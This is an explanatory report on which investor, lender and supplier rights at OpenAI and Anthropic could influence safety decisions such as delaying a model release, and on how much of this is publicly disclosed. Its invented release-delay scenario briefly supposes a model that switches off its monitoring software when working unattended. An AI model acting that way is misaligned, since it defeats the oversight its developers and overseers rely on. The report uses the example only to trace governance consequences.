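# Which investor control rights over frontier AI labs' safety decisions should be public

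## Frontier labs, their investors and the decisions at stake

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. In December 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. Google and Meta can largely fund their models from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside money, much of it from companies that also supply their chips and data centres. The agreements behind that money can give an investor or supplier a control right, meaning a contractual or charter right to make, block, delay or penalise a company's decision.

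A safety decision is a decision to train, test, delay, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to change the rules for making such decisions. Some of these decisions affect whether a dangerous model reaches the public. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had discussed pausing when its models reach new levels of capability, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Altman also defended OpenAI's complicated corporate structure, saying the company must be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If he is right, it matters which shareholders, lenders and suppliers could stop such a decision, and whether anyone outside the company could find out.

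### Why the labs need outside money

Training a large model uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more computing capacity. The industry calls this capacity compute, and a lab has to reserve it long before the model brings in any revenue. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion in new investment, lists compute, distribution and capital as the company's three requirements.

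OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Its costs and expenses were $34 billion, so its operating loss was about $21 billion, and other charges made up the rest. The company projected that it would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, compared with roughly $130 billion on its balance sheet, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

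Anthropic has burned far less cash. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand in October. He put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. The company has to earn or raise the difference, and until it does, it depends on the people who supply money and chips.

### Who backs the labs, and who files accounts

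| Lab | Principal backers | Public accounts, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | None; confidential draft submitted June 2026, listing planned for 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google; also Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, venture firms and sovereign funds | Yes, since its November 2026 offering |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner | Through SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
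| Google's AI labs | Alphabet, the parent company | Through Alphabet |
| Meta's AI labs | Meta, the parent company | Through Meta |

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial company. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, and notes that only the foundation appoints the board. Those percentages date from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and share sales since then have probably diluted both stakes. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July and held roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times.

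When Anthropic went public, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and several other chip companies also bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the offering. Earlier backers include venture firms such as Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined a May 2026 funding round, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean fund that helped lead it.

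Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) reads such stakes as hedges on the investors' own AI work, and suspects that they stay below control only because control would raise concerns. That is a guess about motive, but outsiders do face a difficulty in judging these stakes, because one small enough to look passive can come with a contract that gives the investor an active role.

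Companies listed on a US exchange file accounts and some of their contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but most private companies do not. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement for a public share offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). SEC staff can read a confidential S-1 before the company files it openly and the public gets access. Altman then ruled out a 2026 listing, and on December 4 Forlini still described OpenAI as privately held, with its full results unpublished.

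AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates SpaceX's final prospectus to June 12, 2026. SpaceX's filings cover the whole group, including its rocket business, and Alphabet's and Meta's filings also cover their whole groups. A contract that would dominate an independent lab's accounts may be a small item in a parent company's. But a lab funded by its parent has less need to sell rights to outsiders, which is why most of the known examples concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

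### Where the rights sit

An investor's rights are usually spread across several documents. The charter, a company's founding document, creates its classes of shares and sets what each class may vote on. It can also require the consent of one class before the company takes certain actions. A stockholders' agreement binds particular holders, for instance on how they vote or whom they nominate as directors. An investors' rights agreement typically covers access to information and the sale of shares, and sometimes adds consent rights.

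Lenders and suppliers use other contracts. Under a note purchase agreement, an investor lends money in return for notes, which are often convertible into shares. The agreement sets the conditions for each payment and the events that count as default. A cloud contract fixes computing capacity, price, minimum spending and notice periods. A licence lets a partner use, host or resell a model. A side letter gives one investor terms that the others lack, and outsiders can easily miss it because the main agreements need not mention it.

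Anthropic's registration statement made many of these documents public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the statement's 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google. The inventory contains no general cloud services contract, although Anthropic has committed well over $200 billion to Amazon and Google for cloud capacity.

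Anthropic's corporate form can suggest that its investors have little say. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status gives directors legal room to hold back a lucrative model, but the company must still honor its contracts, including any that require a payment if a model is late. Delaware law lets stockholders, but not members of the public, enforce the balancing requirement in court.

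All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are nonvoting, which means they carry an economic interest but no vote on ordinary company matters. An investor without votes may still be able to affect a decision through a licence, a loan with conditions or a contract for chips, so the list of shareholders is a poor guide to who has influence.

### One postponed release, step by step

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on March 1. In January its testers find that the model sometimes switches off its monitoring software when working unattended. The safety staff ask for a three-month delay, and the chief executive agrees. This invented case shows where an investor could use a control right to influence a safety decision. Its contract terms are also invented unless a real company is named.

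The chief executive takes the plan to the board. An investor that appoints a majority of the directors can decide the matter by having them vote to keep the March date. An investor with one seat cannot control the vote, but its director can argue against waiting and hears the test result before anyone outside the company does.

The board approves the postponement, which leaves a budget shortfall, so the lab wants to borrow. Its agreement with an early investor forbids new debt above a set amount without that investor's consent. By refusing, the investor can block the loan and, in practice, perhaps the postponement too. Such a clause need not mention models or safety, so someone searching the agreement for those words could miss it.

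Meanwhile the lab wants a few security firms to examine the model, but it has signed a parity clause, which obliges it to offer a partner models as good, and as early, as it offers anyone else. Depending on the drafting, giving the model to the security firms could oblige the lab to give it to the partner too, for sale to the partner's customers. The lab would then have to choose between releasing the model widely and not sharing it at all. A licence could go further by giving the partner a right to the finished model and letting it release the model on its own schedule. The partner would then decide on the release, whatever the lab's board had resolved.

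The testers then find the same flaw in an older model already on sale through a cloud company. The contract requires the lab to give sixty days' notice before withdrawing a product. This right delays the withdrawal but doesn't prevent it, so customers go on using the model for two months.

Finally, delaying the new model could cost the lab money. An investor has promised a further payment if the lab reaches a revenue target by June, and the lab will miss the target without the new model. Google's April 2026 commitment to Anthropic is broadly similar. Nolan reported that it consisted of $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion contingent on milestones. The lab must also keep making minimum payments for compute. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon, which it owes "regardless of actual usage", average about $2.3 billion a month if spread evenly over their terms. Not all of that would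 be a cost of waiting, since the lab can use the chips for older models or more testing. But a right of this sort penalises a delay without forbidding it, and directors who know the cost may choose differently.

Investors can also use the same rights in favour of caution. If a lab needs an investor's consent to change its release policy, that investor could block changes that would weaken it. Whether a right helps or harms safety depends on who holds it and what they want, which is often not clear from the text of the clause.

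### Leverage that needs no clause

An investor can also influence a lab's decisions without any formal right, by declining to join the next funding round or signaling that it might. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, first. A lab that depends on its partners for revenue and computing has reason to keep them content even where no contract requires it.

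OpenAI's position at the end of 2026 was weaker. Forlini reported that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round after lowering both the amount and the valuation, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a reported push for staff to put short-term revenue ahead of new users. Neither account connects this pressure to a particular safety decision, but under these conditions OpenAI would probably listen to a hesitant investor.

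Investors can also exert this kind of influence through government. Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about an Anthropic model before a crackdown by the Trump administration, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Because Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic as well as its supplier and reseller, its chief executive is more likely than most people to be heard. The concerns came before the crackdown, but that does not show they caused it.

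Labs also face pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A lab that fears its rivals may release a model early even if no investor asks it to. Even complete disclosure of control rights would therefore leave some safety decisions unexplained.

Disclosure can cover only written rights, and the question is which of these outsiders should be able to read, and in how much detail. A company could reveal only that a right exists, add who holds it and what triggers it, or publish the whole text with the numbers. Anthropic's exhibits fall somewhere in between. They show that Google may tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets, as Rijo found. Readers therefore still cannot tell whether a three-month postponement would put that money at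 risk.

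## Board seats, votes and vetoes

Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in its financing contracts but published a good deal about who elects and removes its directors. Those rights matter to safety decisions because the board appoints the chief executive and can overrule the executives on a release. An investor who elects no directors may still have a veto, the right to block a decision by withholding consent. Investment agreements call this a protective provision. Venture investors can commonly veto mergers, new debt and changes to the charter. Rights to be consulted, to receive advance notice or to attend board meetings without a vote are weaker, because they let an investor learn of a plan in time to argue about it but not block it.

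### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 divides the company's common stock into five classes. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the final November prospectus puts the board at seven seats.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
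| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

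The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, cannot order the company to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to act before the release date.

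Some press accounts describe the trustees as having more power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says they can block important decisions. The charter in force just before the offering seems to have given them a weaker right. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that they were entitled to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes the notice is meant to let the trustees act through their directors, which may be all the Journal meant by blocking.

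The Trust's majority has also been less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. In early October 2026 one of its seats was empty, after a director resigned in May, so its appointees made up three of the six sitting directors. The other three included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who under the charter of the time broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over postponing a model, Amodei's side would have won. Zinner adds that under the new structure, filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the Trust could fill only three seats, which is less than a majority.

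The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, so an executive learns in advance who will join the body that elects most of the directors. The notice gives her an opportunity to object, but not a veto. The Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from having an independent nominating committee, and that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic such a company.

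Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees are a charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. None comes from AI safety research. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good-governance body and not an AI safety body, which is hard to dispute given its current membership.

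### What the founders control

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. This lets the founders elect the three directors the Trust does not choose and win almost any other shareholder vote. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of shareholder votes. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control.

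The founders cast more than 50.1 percent of the vote in practice, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply roughly 17 billion shares, and at least a third of those are nonvoting. On that basis the founders own about 15 percent of Class A, which raises their share of the general vote by some 7 points, to around 57 percent. The chief executive also votes the shares of two charities. Rijo found the irrevocable proxies that authorize this among the exhibits.

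However, a majority of the founders still in the founders' company must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If all seven remain, a majority is four, so the two Amodeis need two other founders to vote with them. If there is no majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes, and public shareholders could then decide the outcome.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class A would then control the whole general vote, but it could not change the board quickly, because Anthropic's directors would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, and only about a third of the seats would come up each year. The Class T share has no expiry date, so an investor who bought up Class A after the founders had gone would still face a board majority chosen by the Trust.

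### What Amazon and Google can block

All of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, and so are those that Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought alongside the offering. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share only when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so these companies don't gain votes by keeping their shares.

Anthropic's agreements also cap ownership. Rijo reports a cap of 12 percent for Amazon, and the reported cap for Google is 14.99 percent. Amazon held 14.6 percent after the offering, so its cap cannot cover all its shares and may apply only to those acquired under one agreement. Google's cap is consistent with a March 2025 New York Times report, based on court documents, that Google could own at most 15 percent and had no vote, board seat or board observer.

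Delaware law gives holders of nonvoting shares a vote in one case. A company cannot amend its charter to worsen the rights of a class of shares unless a majority of that class consents. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about another 5 percent in Class N, and the other partners hold smaller amounts. Amazon has less than half of the class, but Amazon and Google together almost certainly have more than half. They could jointly veto an amendment that, for example, removed their right to convert shares on a sale, though it is hard to see how this veto would affect a decision about a model.

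### Who can overrule the Trust

The trustees' independence matters little if someone else can abolish the Trust, and for three years outsiders could not tell who could. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, presented the Trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation, based on a special class of shares. A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

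Under one option in an older version of the charter, amending the Trust arrangement required 85 percent of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page that an AI model checked against the charter. Nonvoting shares don't count toward that total. Suppose 30 percent of a company's shares carry no vote. Then 85 percent of the voting power is 59.5 percent of all the shares, and any group with a little over 10.5 percent of all the shares can block the change. Nonvoting stock kept Amazon and Google from voting against the Trust, but it also meant that owners of a smaller part of the company could change the arrangement.

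By September 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no provision in it that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still secret, as was a voting agreement that might have specified how the Trust was to use its share. On October 22 the Journal article still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement.

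The 85 percent figure therefore applies to the private company, not the listed one. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E shares, which have no economic value and, according to Popular AI, carry votes on specified protections. The majority required within each group matters a great deal, as does the independence of the employees, whose managers answer to the founders.

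Outside shareholders have lost most of the threat that the essay described. In any general vote, everyone except the founders' company has 49.9 percent between them, which fails even where a bare majority would do. The founders need help only when the bar is higher:

| Share of the general vote required | Class A support needed in addition to Class F |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | None |
| Two-thirds | 33 percent |
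| 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 85 percent | 70 percent |

These figures illustrate the weight of the Class F share. Separate rules govern overruling the Trust, and under them the employees' class appears to have the role that Class A has in the table.

The filing settled the complaint about secrecy, though only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public. It also changed the complaint about power. Critics had worried that investors would remove the Trust when safety became expensive, but the seven people who can now remove it run the company. A trust of this kind exists at least partly to check the people who run the company, and how much the change matters depends on one's confidence in those seven.

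### A list of vetoes that outsiders could not read

Before the offering, Anthropic's venture investors elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, through their voting preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain matters to be approved by either this director or 61 percent of the whole board. The charter did not name those matters but referred to a list in another agreement, which Anthropic kept private.

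The odd percentage makes sense on a small board. Three directors out of five are 60 percent, so the rule required a fourth. On a board of seven it required five, so four directors appointed by the Trust would have needed the vote of the investors' director or another colleague. The right could therefore have stopped a decision that the Trust's directors supported, but it was not a full veto, because a large enough majority could still approve the decision.

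Whether the right affected safety depended entirely on the list. The right was ordinary if the list covered only share issues and mergers, but if it included model licences or large changes in spending, an investor's director could have had a say in whether the lab could afford to wait. The charter showed that the right existed but revealed almost nothing about what it did. The provision was gone by September 2026, although loops suspected that the investors' rights agreement, then unpublished, still gave the director some powers. Anthropic later filed an investors' rights agreement with its registration statement.

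### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

At OpenAI, a nonprofit holds the power that Anthropic divides between trustees and founders. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. To do so, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based. Both secured written commitments, which Kathleen Jennings of Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and Rob Bonta of California set out in a memorandum of understanding with the company.

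Under these terms, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction and must weigh profit even when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

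The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can directly require safeguards for a release, and it can halt one even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. In the March 1 example, the committee could stop the launch without the consent of OpenAI Group's board or any shareholder. Anthropic's trustees would have to go through the directors. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. loops lists both as Trust appointees, but inferred Liddell's appointment by a process of elimination.

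The main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is who sits on its boards. At the restructuring, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The exception was the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who may observe the commercial board's meetings but is not a member. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the commercial board within a year, counting Kolter, but two directors could not outvote the rest. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees. Its holding in OpenAI Group is by far its largest asset, so a costly postponement would reduce what it can spend on charity.

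The two attorneys general also obtained advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, which gives them time to object but does not require OpenAI to tell anyone else.

Investors had considerable power over the restructuring. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement, although Microsoft elected no directors, and the two spent months negotiating over Microsoft's stake and its licence to OpenAI's technology. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, disclosed in the spring of 2025 that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank's condition did not mention safety, but the restructuring determined who would oversee safety at OpenAI. The attorneys general were bargaining over the committee's powers as SoftBank's deadline approached.

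The public learned of this condition because SoftBank is a listed company and announced it. OpenAI has not published its investment agreements with SoftBank, Nvidia or the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, so any vetoes or notice rights in them are unknown. Nvidia's rights as an Anthropic shareholder are clearer, because the stock it bought alongside the offering has no vote.

### Consultation, notice and observers

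Much of what outsiders know about the weaker rights comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information. Its staff found that the terms varied, and that the cloud companies' rights included being consulted on some of the labs' decisions, getting advance notice of others and, in Microsoft's case, having an observer on the board. The staff described these rights in general terms and did not publish the contracts, so readers often could not tell which decisions a lab had to consult its investor about.

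The scope of a right matters more than its name. Notice before a sale of the company has little to do with safety, but thirty days' notice to a cloud partner before the lab restricts a model could affect a safety decision. The partner could not forbid the restriction, but it would have a month to lobby directors, hint that it might not join the next funding round, or complain to officials. A right to be consulted would add an obligation for the lab to listen. Either right can also support caution, as with the Trust's notice of model transfers at Anthropic.

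A board observer attends meetings and normally receives the directors' papers but cannot vote. Companies usually reserve the right to exclude observers when the board takes legal advice or discusses a conflict of interest. Unlike directors, observers generally owe no duties to the company or its shareholders, and they can openly act for the investor that sent them. A US appeals court relied partly on that difference in *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019). It held that investors could not sue two nonvoting observers under the law that lets them sue directors over a misleading registration statement, because the observers did not perform functions similar to a director's.

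Microsoft gained its observer seat at OpenAI after November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, when competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership, and said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary. OpenAI then planned regular meetings to brief its main partners and investors. Microsoft probably lost little influence, because it still had its stake, its licence and its position as OpenAI's main supplier of computing. Anyone looking only at board seats would have greatly overestimated how much the relationship had changed.

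### November 2023

The events that led to the observer seat are the best test so far of how much an investor without a vote can do. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no director, no vote and no formal power to intervene. According to Axios, it learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

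Microsoft could, however, change what would happen if the board stood firm. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs and threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. Nadella's offer was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology. Microsoft also had money to withhold. Semafor reported that the company had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the sum was cloud credits.

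OpenAI announced Altman's return late on November 21. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

Microsoft's leverage worked only in combination with the staff's. The employees had their own reasons to oppose the dismissal, including that it had put in doubt a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion. If they had been willing to stay, Microsoft would have had to cut off money or computing to get its way, which would have damaged its own investment. But without Microsoft's offer to hire them, several hundred people would have had to find new employers one by one, and the board might have waited them out. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority later looked into the partnership and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, which is consistent with this episode.

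The case is less direct as evidence about safety because no particular model was in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, whose summary of the review attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are compatible, because a board that cannot rely on what it is told about safety has a reason to lose trust. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the directors could not make it last five days, even though their legal power to dismiss the chief executive was undisputed. A board that ordered a long and expensive delay might meet the same opposition.

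The same conflict would go differently at Anthropic. Suppose the Trust replaced several directors and the new board dismissed the chief executive. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could overrule the Trust by voting, so they would not need to win by threatening to leave, as founders and staff did at OpenAI. Rijo notes that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so walking out would weaken them.

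Amazon and Google would not take part in that vote. Each could still do what Microsoft did and offer jobs and chips to whichever side left, since both supply Anthropic's computing and develop their own models. The value of that offer would depend on whether the investor could keep using Claude without Anthropic's cooperation, which its class of shares does not determine.

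## Rights over model release and access to the technology

In an interview published on November 21, 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, the computing, the data and "all of the rights to continue the innovation". FTC staff later quoted the remark in their study of AI partnerships. The same rights matter if OpenAI stays in business but decides to hold a model back, because a partner with its own copy might not have to wait for OpenAI to release it.

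A deployment right entitles a partner to receive, host, sell or release a lab's model, or to get it at the same time as others. How much the right limits the lab depends partly on what the partner physically holds.

### What a partner can hold

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. A lab that keeps control of the weights can let a partner's customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests and answers between programs. The lab can later shut off that access. If the lab hands over the weights, it can still withdraw the model from its own service, but the partner's copy keeps working, and only the contract can oblige the partner to switch it off.

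Microsoft has had copies of OpenAI's models since at least 2020. In October of that year, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman added that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves", but he did not mention any power to stop Microsoft from releasing a model first. Microsoft began offering a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and on March 14, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on it. People had been using GPT-4 through Microsoft for about five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name.

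Partners can also acquire a lab's technical knowledge. FTC staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. One cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one partnership let the companies place employees inside each other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. If a lab pauses work on a dangerous technique, its partner may already know it and be building a competing model.

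### The original clause on artificial general intelligence

The 2019 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI limited Microsoft's licence to technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of work. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI. The clause worked as a safety term because it denied an investor access to the most powerful model, however much the investor had paid.

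The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to The Decoder's summary of an earlier report by The Information, the systems also had to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion for early investors, a condition the companies apparently agreed to after 2019.

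Under the profit condition, Microsoft's rights would have continued if OpenAI withheld a model it considered too dangerous to sell, which is when a safety-minded board might most want to end them. The withheld model would earn nothing, so it would bring the company no closer to $100 billion. If the condition meant the ability to earn that much rather than actual earnings, the board could have argued that an unsold model met it, but would have needed to defend a forecast.

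The original wording has a similar problem. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure a system's economic performance without deploying it, or while legal or ethical concerns slow its use. It concludes that the clause was not concrete or easy to observe. The vague definition gave the board discretion, but it also gave Microsoft grounds to dispute any declaration. It also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare early, so even a declaration made purely for safety would have looked like a bargaining move.

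### The terms of October 2025

The companies rewrote the arrangement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Under the new terms, described in their joint announcement *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

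Extending the licence to models made after AGI probably mattered more for safety than the panel, which has received most of the commentary. Under the original clause, a declaration of AGI would have kept the new system from Microsoft. From October 2025, a verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusivity and some payments, but Microsoft would still get the system. The guardrails were all that remained of the original protection, and they seem to apply only to models made after AGI, since the announcement mentions no such condition for earlier ones.

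Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies define research to include models intended only for internal use, so Microsoft would apparently still have rights to a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to sell and kept for its own staff. However, the announcement excludes model weights and architecture from research and lists them among the rights that Microsoft keeps for longer. It does not make clear how the contract treats the weights of an internal model.

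Other terms affected who could release what:

- Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, apparently a cap on their size. The companies described the thresholds only as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.
- OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria".
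- API products that OpenAI developed with third parties had to run exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI could, however, give US national security customers API access on any cloud.

The open-weight term suggests that Microsoft previously had some say over such releases. Its involvement could make OpenAI more cautious about releasing models, which matters because a lab cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. But Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and would lose business to a free one that was nearly as good, so the criteria may be meant more to protect sales than to limit danger.

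The exception for national security customers also shows how an exclusivity term can hinder safety work without referring to safety. A lab bound to one cloud provider might have to ask that provider before letting a government agency examine a model on another company's secure cloud.

### What changed in 2026

On February 27, 2026, when Amazon and others invested in OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own relationship had not changed. According to OpenAI's copy of the statement, Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the AGI clause through its successive versions, quotes a line from the statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it also stayed the same.

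Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), dated April 27, gives the new terms:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Models made after AGI | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
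| Microsoft's rights to research | Through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API access exclusive to Azure until AGI, with exceptions | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap, whatever the technology's progress |
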